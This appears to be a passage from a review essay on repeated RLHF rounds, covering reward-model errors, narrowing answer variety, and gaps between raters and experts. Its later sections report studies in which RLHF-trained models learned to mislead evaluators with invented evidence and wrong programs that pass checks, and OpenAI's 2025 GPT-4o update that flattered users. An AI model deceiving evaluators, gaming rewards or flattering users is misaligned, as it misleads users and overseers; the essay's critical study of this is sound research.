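Gauthier and colleagues tested their argument in a simulation where each answer was a list of ten numbers. True quality peaked at 10 points for one list and fell steeply around it. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 training steps and then supplied five new answers, each labelled with its exact quality. The reward model trained only on the 50 answers from the latest ten iterations.

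The standard loop at first moved towards the optimum and then drifted away from it, whereas the corrected loop ended close to it. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave the same picture. However, the corrected loop had a large advantage. Its correction for an answer y was

−γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where U(y) is the true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r(y)‖ measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The policy's training signal therefore included the true quality of every answer. Anyone who had that information could train the policy on it directly and do without a reward model. The experiment is better evidence that the standard loop can fail than that the correction is a practical remedy.

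### How errors survive accurate labels

By the paper's algebra, a training step on an overrated answer lowers that answer's score, and lowers it more when the error is larger. It is therefore not obvious how exact labels could reinforce an error. If retraining makes the reward model worse, it must do so on other answers.

An appendix to the paper describes how the policy moves to a region that the reward model overrates, and the refit corrects the scores there, but by then the policy has moved on to another region with few labels. This only requires errors to reappear in new regions, so it is a weaker claim than the paper's main one, that feedback on bad answers reinforces the errors that produced them.

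Further runs of the standard loop point to two conditions that allow this collapse. One is a small network. The collapse largely disappeared when the layers had 256 units instead of 32. A small network is less able to correct its scores in one region without changing them in another, much as the length-only model could not lower one score without lowering both.

Keeping all past answers also let the standard loop approach the optimum, while keeping only the latest 1, 50 or 500 made no consistent difference. Even 500 answers cover only 100 of the 4,000 iterations. The policy's random variation also shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so late in the run a short memory would have held many nearly identical answers.

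The paper proves that retraining can leave the reward model's errors uncorrected in an extreme case, where the reward model is a weighted sum of the numbers in the answer and the policy gives one answer per round. The answer that scores highest under those weights is always a multiple of the weights. Refitting on that answer alone can scale all the weights together but cannot change their proportions. If the proportions are wrong at the start, they stay wrong, and the policy settles on an answer that is worse than the best possible one. A label on almost any other answer would give the reward model the missing information.

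Repeated feedback need not involve any of these conditions. In the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the gap between proxy and gold scores shrank when every refit used all the labels collected so far, which agrees with the full-history run here. The two studies suggest that retraining on the policy's answers does harm mainly when the reward model is too simple for the task or is no longer trained on older labels.

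### The test with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also ran a 500-step loop with the 1-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained to imitate one. Standard training picked the answer with the highest reward score, and the corrected methods added the steering correction before picking. The reward model then learned from a single comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer. Only its final layer was trainable, so it could reweight its existing features but not learn new ones.

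One version of the correction used the simulated true preference, and the other estimated the reward model's error from how its predictions had changed at the last update. For instance, if the update had narrowed an answer's lead over the reference, the method inferred that the reward model had overrated that answer. The estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time. A larger language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the finished policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

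| Correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the true preference | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

As in the ten-dimensional simulation, the first version had extra information, because it used the true preference about all eight candidates while standard training received one label per step. The 54.6% figure matters for practice, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one training run of each method, and its p-value is 0.029 on a one-sided test, where a two-sided test would give 0.057.

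The "true preference" also makes the result harder to interpret, because it came from a frozen copy of the policy's starting model and favoured answers to which that copy assigned high probability. A correction based on it pulls the policy back towards its starting point, rather like a KL penalty, so the corrected policy may have won partly because it had changed less. Including the untrained starting model in the comparison would have tested this.

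Caution may also have helped, because the judge was told to penalize confident false statements. In half of the ten published examples, the version that consulted the true preference declined to answer or said it had no information, even when asked which Gulf state's name begins with "United".

More basically, comparing two finished policies cannot show that either got worse over the rounds. The standard policy might have improved steadily, but less than the other. Showing collapse would require comparing versions of a policy saved at different steps, and assessing the reward model would require measuring its accuracy on new pairs at each step. The paper reports neither for the language model.

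### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

A reward model can misjudge many answers without visible harm, as long as the policy trained alongside it never writes them. These errors can show up when a new policy trains on the finished reward model. In experiments with running robots, McKinney and colleagues found that training the first robot for longer made new robots trained on the finished reward model perform worse. They trained ten reward models at each training length, each on 2,000 comparisons, and five new robots on every reward model, so the finding does not depend on one unlucky run.

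In the two-room world, results depended largely on chance, because the outer room was rarely labelled and its scores depended mostly on how the network happened to generalise. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse.

McKinney and colleagues argue from this that if a reward model cannot train a second policy, the procedure has learned a policy and not a reward function. That may be acceptable to a team that wants one good policy and will discard the reward model. It matters if the team plans to train a larger model on the same scores, switch to a stronger training algorithm or publish the reward model for others to use.

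It also matters within the loop whenever each round restarts the policy. A restarted policy begins with the weaker answers of the original model, and a reward model fitted only to the latest policy's answers has no recent labels for them. Old labels cover those answers, which may be another reason why keeping all the labels worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The danger is probably smaller for chat assistants than for robots, since a language model's first answers are usually sensible, whereas an untrained robot cannot run at all.

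In the robot experiments, the true reward was close to a simple weighted sum of the robot's measurements, and the authors say that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes. In a small grid world, the learned reward moved further from the true one after about 400,000 steps of training, but new agents did no worse.

High accuracy on the latest policy's answers shows that the reward model can rank those answers, but not how well it ranks others. McKinney and colleagues recommend training a new policy on the learned reward model as a standard test. For a chat assistant, a team could freeze the final reward model, use it to train a new policy from the original model, and ask people to compare the result with the policy trained during the feedback rounds. This needs another training run but no new labels for the reward model.

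### When the answers become too similar

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on fewer kinds of answer, so raters see pairs of more similar answers. In the padded-answer example, padded answers made up 46% of the policy's output after the first period of training, so about half of all pairs set a padded answer against another kind. After the correction they made up 0.7%, and fewer than 3 pairs in 200 would include one. If the reward model later stopped penalizing padding, a new batch of labels would contain little evidence of the error.

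Labels on close pairs are also less informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two answers differ by 1.8 points, 86% of people will choose the better one. At a difference of 0.2 points, only 55% will, and finding out which answer is better takes at least fifty times as many labels.

Several studies have measured the narrowing. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses, a measure of their variety, fell continuously during RLHF. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to mathematics problems for six rounds, using known answers to check which solutions were correct. The variety of the solutions declined from round to round, and it fell faster when the model wrote 50 solutions per problem than when it wrote 10.

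Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, studied a loop in which a language model judges its own answers and trains by DPO on the best and worst of them. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, according to a separate AI judge. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so its training signal weakens as they become more alike.

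These loops used automatic labels, and none of the three papers tracked a reward model's accuracy as variety fell. The papers show that the answers available for new labels become less varied. How much this harms a reward model trained on human choices has not been measured. Some loss of variety is also intended, since a policy that has learned to stop writing bad answers no longer supplies examples of them.

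### Preferences that are split or circular

Repeated rounds can narrow the policy's answers more than people's preferences justify. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated rounds of a method related to DPO that trains directly on each answer's chance of winning. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the policy starts by giving each half the time, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. If the penalty always measures distance from the original policy, the share of A settles at 73%. If it measures distance from the previous round's policy, each round multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, and A's share reaches 99.3% after five rounds, even though 40% of people prefer B.

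Chen and colleagues proved that the variety of the policy's answers eventually falls to zero when the reference is always the latest policy and preferences are consistently ordered, even if some of the sampled answers come from a fixed, varied source. Tying the penalty partly to the original policy prevents a complete collapse, but if the penalty is weak, the policy can still concentrate heavily on a few answers. This loss of variety is a drawback of moving the reference each round, which other researchers have recommended to keep good answers from becoming rare.

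Circular preferences can instead make the policy swing between answers indefinitely, as in the earlier example where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one. If all the samples come from the current policy and the reference is the original policy, which gives each answer equally often, the formula of Chen and colleagues predicts these swings when β is below about 0.10. If the reference is a mixture with a weight of 0.9 on the current policy, the threshold rises to about 0.22. A team might mistake the resulting changes in its measurements from round to round for progress.

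The researchers simulated the same updates on preferences derived from human ratings of real answers. Of the roughly 5,000 sets of preferences they used, only 118 were circular, and the rest had a consistent order. Stronger updates and a reference that moved more led to larger swings in the circular sets and less variety in the consistent ones. The simulations did not include a language model, so they test the mathematics on realistic preferences but do not show how fast a real policy would lose variety.

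### Keeping the pairs different

The simplest remedy is to draw the two answers from different models. Anthropic's team did this by showing raters answers from several saved versions of the policy, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls only a partial solution. Versions from one training run tend to answer in similar ways. Meta went further with Llama 3, pairing answers from models trained on different mixtures of data and by different methods. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators could also edit the answer they preferred, which added a third, better answer to the ranking. These edits can introduce answers that none of the models would have written.

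Wang and colleagues built pairs using answers from earlier and later versions of the model. They took the rejected answer from the initial model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst, and the chosen answer from a briefly trained "future" version whenever that answer scored higher. After two rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary self-judging loop after four rounds with similar compute. But a reward model learns little about fine distinctions from pairs in which the rejected answer is obviously worse.

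Qin and colleagues kept solutions from all earlier rounds in the pool, but this alone did not reliably increase variety. It worked better when they also selected solutions that differed from one another. They removed extreme outliers first, because selecting for difference alone had picked poor solutions and appeared to lower accuracy. On grade-school problems with 50 solutions each, the combined method raised one measure of variety in wording by 45%. The share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts hardly changed, and the share solved at the first attempt was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% without the method.

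*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a more targeted approach for methods that learn from win rates instead of scores. One answer in each pair comes from an earlier policy and the other from a separate "explorer" policy. The method chooses the explorer to produce answers on which the current policy and some alternative could still disagree most, given how little evidence the existing comparisons provide about them. This directs new labels to poorly covered answers that a policy that has narrowed would no longer produce by itself.

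## Do fresh labels bring the reward model closer to experts, or only to the raters?

Refitting a reward model on fresh labels moves it towards the preferences of whoever supplies them. Suppose raters choose a padded answer over a good one 60% of the time, and experts do so only 10% of the time. After 100 comparisons by raters, a team knows the raters' rate to within about 10 percentage points, and after 10,000 to within about 1. More rounds with these raters make that estimate more precise, but the team can't learn the experts' rate without collecting labels from experts.

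Under the Bradley-Terry formula, padded answers score 0.41 points higher than good ones based on the raters' labels, but would score 2.20 points lower based on the experts'. If 10% of the starting policy's answers are padded and the rest are good, training on the raters' scores with β at 0.5 raises the padded share to 20%. Training on the experts' scores would lower it to about 0.1%.

Random mistakes do less damage than a shared preference. If raters had the same view as the experts but marked the wrong answer in a quarter of comparisons, they would choose the padded answer 30% of the time. The reward model would put the difference at 0.85 points instead of 2.20, but it would still rank the good answer first, and more labels would make that ranking more certain. Fresh labels can therefore bring a reward model closer to experts by covering new kinds of answer and averaging out random mistakes,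 but they can't remove a mistake that most raters share.

### How often raters and researchers agreed

In the early projects, the researchers who wrote the instructions were the expert graders. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports how often they agreed with the raters on which of four texts was best, where guessing would give 25% agreement. The figures come from a sample of 100 questions that five raters, and then two of the paper's authors, answered.

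| Pair of people | Cheerful continuations | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, but its appendix table gives those figures for pairs of raters. The table is more detailed and is probably right. Either way, agreement between raters and authors was roughly 15 to 25 percentage points lower than agreement among the authors.

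If the table is right, raters agreed with the authors more than with other raters on cheerful text, but less on summaries. The result on cheerful text is what one would expect if raters were aiming at the same standard as the authors and making random mistakes. The result on summaries suggests that raters shared a standard of their own. The difference is only 8 points, with a standard error of about 5, so it could be chance.

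Other evidence also suggests that raters judged summaries by a separate standard. The policy trained with fresh labels mostly copied sentences from the source, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* says that some raters may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and that the speed of online collection made this hard to catch. Because raters liked the copying, twenty successive reward models trained on the current policy's summaries did not correct it.

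Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each policy and judged 26 of the copying policy's to be accurate, compared with 8 from a policy trained to imitate human-written summaries. The raters were rewarding accuracy, which the researchers wanted, at the expense of other qualities the researchers also wanted.

Disagreement doesn't always mean the raters are wrong. In their later project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. From 143 cases, they examined the 20 in which this preference was strongest. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point and ten contained information not in the article, so the researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable.

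Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons between two answers, where guessing would give 50%. They had selected crowdworkers for writing quality rather than for agreement with the researchers. On about 320 test pairs, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This could happen if the model had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' random mistakes.

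The same reward model chose the intended answer in 86% of a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75%. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three comparisons in which the reward model confidently preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In one of them, the preferred answer explained US presidential elections fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. Researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to the error.

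### The same ranking from different labels

A team can miss such disagreements if it looks only at overall results. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares labels from crowdworkers and screened domain experts in MultiPref, a public dataset of answers judged by both groups. The models ranked in the same order under both sets of labels. Yet three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority.

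Both results can be true because differences on single items can cancel out in the average over a whole test set. Crowd labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between finished models. But a reward model learns from individual labels, and the policy can exploit a bias that hardly affects the ranking of existing models.

Expert labels are noisy too. The two experts who judged each item in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. A reward model that agrees with an expert about half the time might therefore be doing as well as another expert would, so studies that measure agreement with experts also need to report how often the experts agree with each other.

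### How Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters

After the copying episode, OpenAI's summarisation team put much more work into training and selecting its raters. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few hired raters and wrote detailed instructions. New raters then went through paid training, where they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

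During the main work, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary before they read the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare raters. The researchers also labelled some comparisons, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

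On summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The raters therefore matched the researchers' own level of agreement, whereas raters in the GPT-2 project had been far below it. The larger reward model agreed with researchers 78% of the time (standard error about 4 points), so it was about as close to the researchers as its raters were.

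This is good evidence that a team can bring paid raters close to its own standard on a task that both understand. It doesn't show which change worked, because Stiennon and colleagues changed the instructions, the training and the pace of collection at the same time. Reading a Reddit post takes no special knowledge, so the same process might do less for medical answers, where raters would have to learn medicine as well as the researchers' preferences.

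The 78% figure also covers only summaries from before reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about later policies. On the hardest comparisons, between two varied summaries from the same trained policy, agreement between researchers fell to about 65%, and the least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time. The task got harder for everyone, and these figures show no sign that raters fell further behind. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%. Much of their original disagreement probably came from details that one of them had overlooked, though people can also talk each other into agreeing.

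### Approval without correctness

Training on raters' preferences could widen the gap if the policy finds wrong answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with answers that could be checked. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per program.

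Wen and colleagues trained policies with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

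They then hired 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

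| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

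The trained models had learned to invent convincing evidence, including quotations with statistics. They had also learned to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the original model often contradicted itself. Their wrong programs became harder to read and passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

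The experiment ran for a single round, so it did not test fresh labels. New labels from the same evaluators would probably have helped little, because they approved about 70% of the wrong answers from the policy trained on the general reward. Refitting the reward model to those judgements would mostly have reinforced the errors. The errors might have been easier to spot if the evaluators had compared two answers instead of judging one at a time.

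Lack of time may have mattered as much as lack of expertise. The correct answers on the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes. A team with a fixed budget might get more accurate labels by giving its existing raters more time.

Similarly, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In the paper's marketplace test, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

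### How a small bias grows

The mathematics of RLHF explains how a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If training finds the exact optimum, then for a given prompt

change in the share of agreeing answers = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the false belief. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ over those answers, m₀ over the rest, and Z over all answers.

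Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement 0.20 points higher. With β at 0.1, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 76%. If the starting policy had agreed only 1% of the time, the share would rise to 7%. The bias therefore affects a policy much less if it rarely agreed with the false belief before RLHF, at least at first.

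Even if raters prefer accurate answers on average, optimisation can still make the policy agree with users more. If a few answers that agree with the user have extremely high scores, strong optimisation will steer the policy towards them. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

They also propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop the trained policy agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting policy did. This changes the policy as little as possible in other respects. But somebody has to recognise the bias first, and be able to tell which beliefs are false.

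### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

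Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who knew its written rules for model behaviour well, had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' reactions and later said this had been the wrong decision.

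The users' ratings and the user test could share a bias because both came from the same kind of people, much as engagement did at Meta. The expert testers were the only independent check, but they were not entirely right either. They worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

It is harder to say how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company published no comparison with the same update without the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery, but users would still be the standard. In its later account, OpenAI went further and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even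 when user tests look good.

### Using expert labels where they count

Replacing raters with experts would remove the gap but be expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images and text, reports paying expert annotators $250 an hour and still struggling to recruit people who could judge the specialised questions. If each comparison took ten minutes, 20,000 labels at that rate would cost about $830,000.

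A cheaper option is to mix some expert labels into the training data, but a small share may not change the result. In the example where raters choose the padded answer 60% of the time and experts choose it 10% of the time, experts would have to supply more than a fifth of the labels before the padded answer lost most comparisons. The mixed labels may also conflict, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on pairs with opposing preferences tended to learn irrelevant features, such as the format of the text.

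Experts may be more useful where raters cannot judge at all. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 found pairs of responses that non-specialists could not easily decide between, and noted that their annotators might lack expertise in some kinds of mathematics and programming. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. If so, another round of non-expert labels on difficult material could make a good reward model worse.

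Testing a reward model takes far fewer expert labels than training one. With 400 expert comparisons, a team could measure its model's agreement with experts to within about 4 or 5 percentage points. At ten minutes per comparison and $250 an hour, the labels would cost about $17,000.

### More raters, clearer standards and AI help

Asking several raters about each pair reduces random mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs.

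However, voting can make a shared bias worse. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the padded answer, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time, which is further from the experts' 10%. High agreement between raters is therefore reassuring only if somebody has checked that they agree for the right reasons.

Written standards can address a bias that raters share, if the people who write the standards know about it. The GPT-2 researchers could have told raters how to treat copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a ranked list of criteria for comparing summaries, with the essence of the post first and style last. For separate ratings of accuracy, they capped the score at 5 out of 7 if a summary contained anything not in the post. They also added answers to questions that the first raters had asked. Experts could revise such a rubric after every round to cover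 the new faults that appear in each policy's output. Neither project tested the effect of its instructions separately from its other measures.

AI systems can also help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program, breaking a task into parts or debating each other. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such tools had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. An AI helper might also move raters further from the experts. The judges in *Whose Gold?* agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, so a helper with the same tendency would reinforce the raters' existing view.

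### What raters believe about the policy

A rater's choice can also depend on what they think the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If raters assume the car drives perfectly and reward the cliff road, an imperfect policy may learn to take that road and drive off the cliff.

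There is a proven limit on the reward lost to a rater's errors in a simple case with a finite list of situations and no random mistakes in the labels. If a rater misjudges the long-run value of an action by δ, the trained policy's total reward falls short by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.5 could lower the total reward by up to 5 points.

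In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater believed that it did. When half the agent's moves were random, a rater who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who assumed that none were. But when 10% of moves were random, the rater who wrongly assumed that none were did better, with a return of 3.1 compared with 1.5.

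To test whether real people's beliefs affect their choices, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the choices they were extremely confident about. Those who saw the crash preferred caution more often than those who saw safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

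Dandekar and colleagues recommend periodically showing raters representative behaviour from the current policy during training. Repeated feedback would make this easy, since each round already produces new examples. They did not test the idea over several rounds or with a language model, though it might matter for language models too. A rater who thinks an assistant knows medicine may reward a confident diagnosis, but may prefer advice to see a doctor after seeing the assistant's mistakes. Accurate beliefs about the assistant would correct that kind of misjudgement, but the rater would still lack medical knowledge.

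### Agreement with experts from round to round

The Anthropic, Llama 2 and CharacterFlywheel papers do not report how often each successive reward model agreed with a fixed group of experts on the current policy's answers. Stiennon and colleagues came closest to reporting this. They trained four generations of reward models on a growing set of labels and monitored agreement between raters and researchers throughout, but they published the reward models' agreement with researchers only for summaries from the supervised model.

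They also checked whether the raters' standards drifted. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and the rate at which raters preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the raters remained consistent on familiar material, but it doesn't show how well they judged the new policies' summaries.

Whether fresh labels bring the reward model closer to experts is the most important gap in the evidence, because the usual measurements could improve even if agreement with experts does not. Suppose that in one round the reward model agrees with raters on 60% of pairs from the current policy, and raters agree with experts on 75% of them. In the next round, the refitted reward model agrees with raters on 72% of the new policy's pairs, but the new answers are more persuasive, and raters agree with experts on only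 60% of them. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the reward model's agreement with experts falls from 55% to 54%.

To tell whether fresh labels bring the reward model closer to experts or only to the raters, a team would have the same experts and the usual raters judge a few hundred pairs from each new policy before those pairs entered the training data. It could then track how often the reward model agreed with the raters and with the experts, and how often the raters agreed with the experts. Having two experts judge each pair independently would show how much agreement was possible. The experts would also need enough time to check each answer properly, since Wen and colleagues found that even experienced readers approved most of the wrong answers when they had three minutes.
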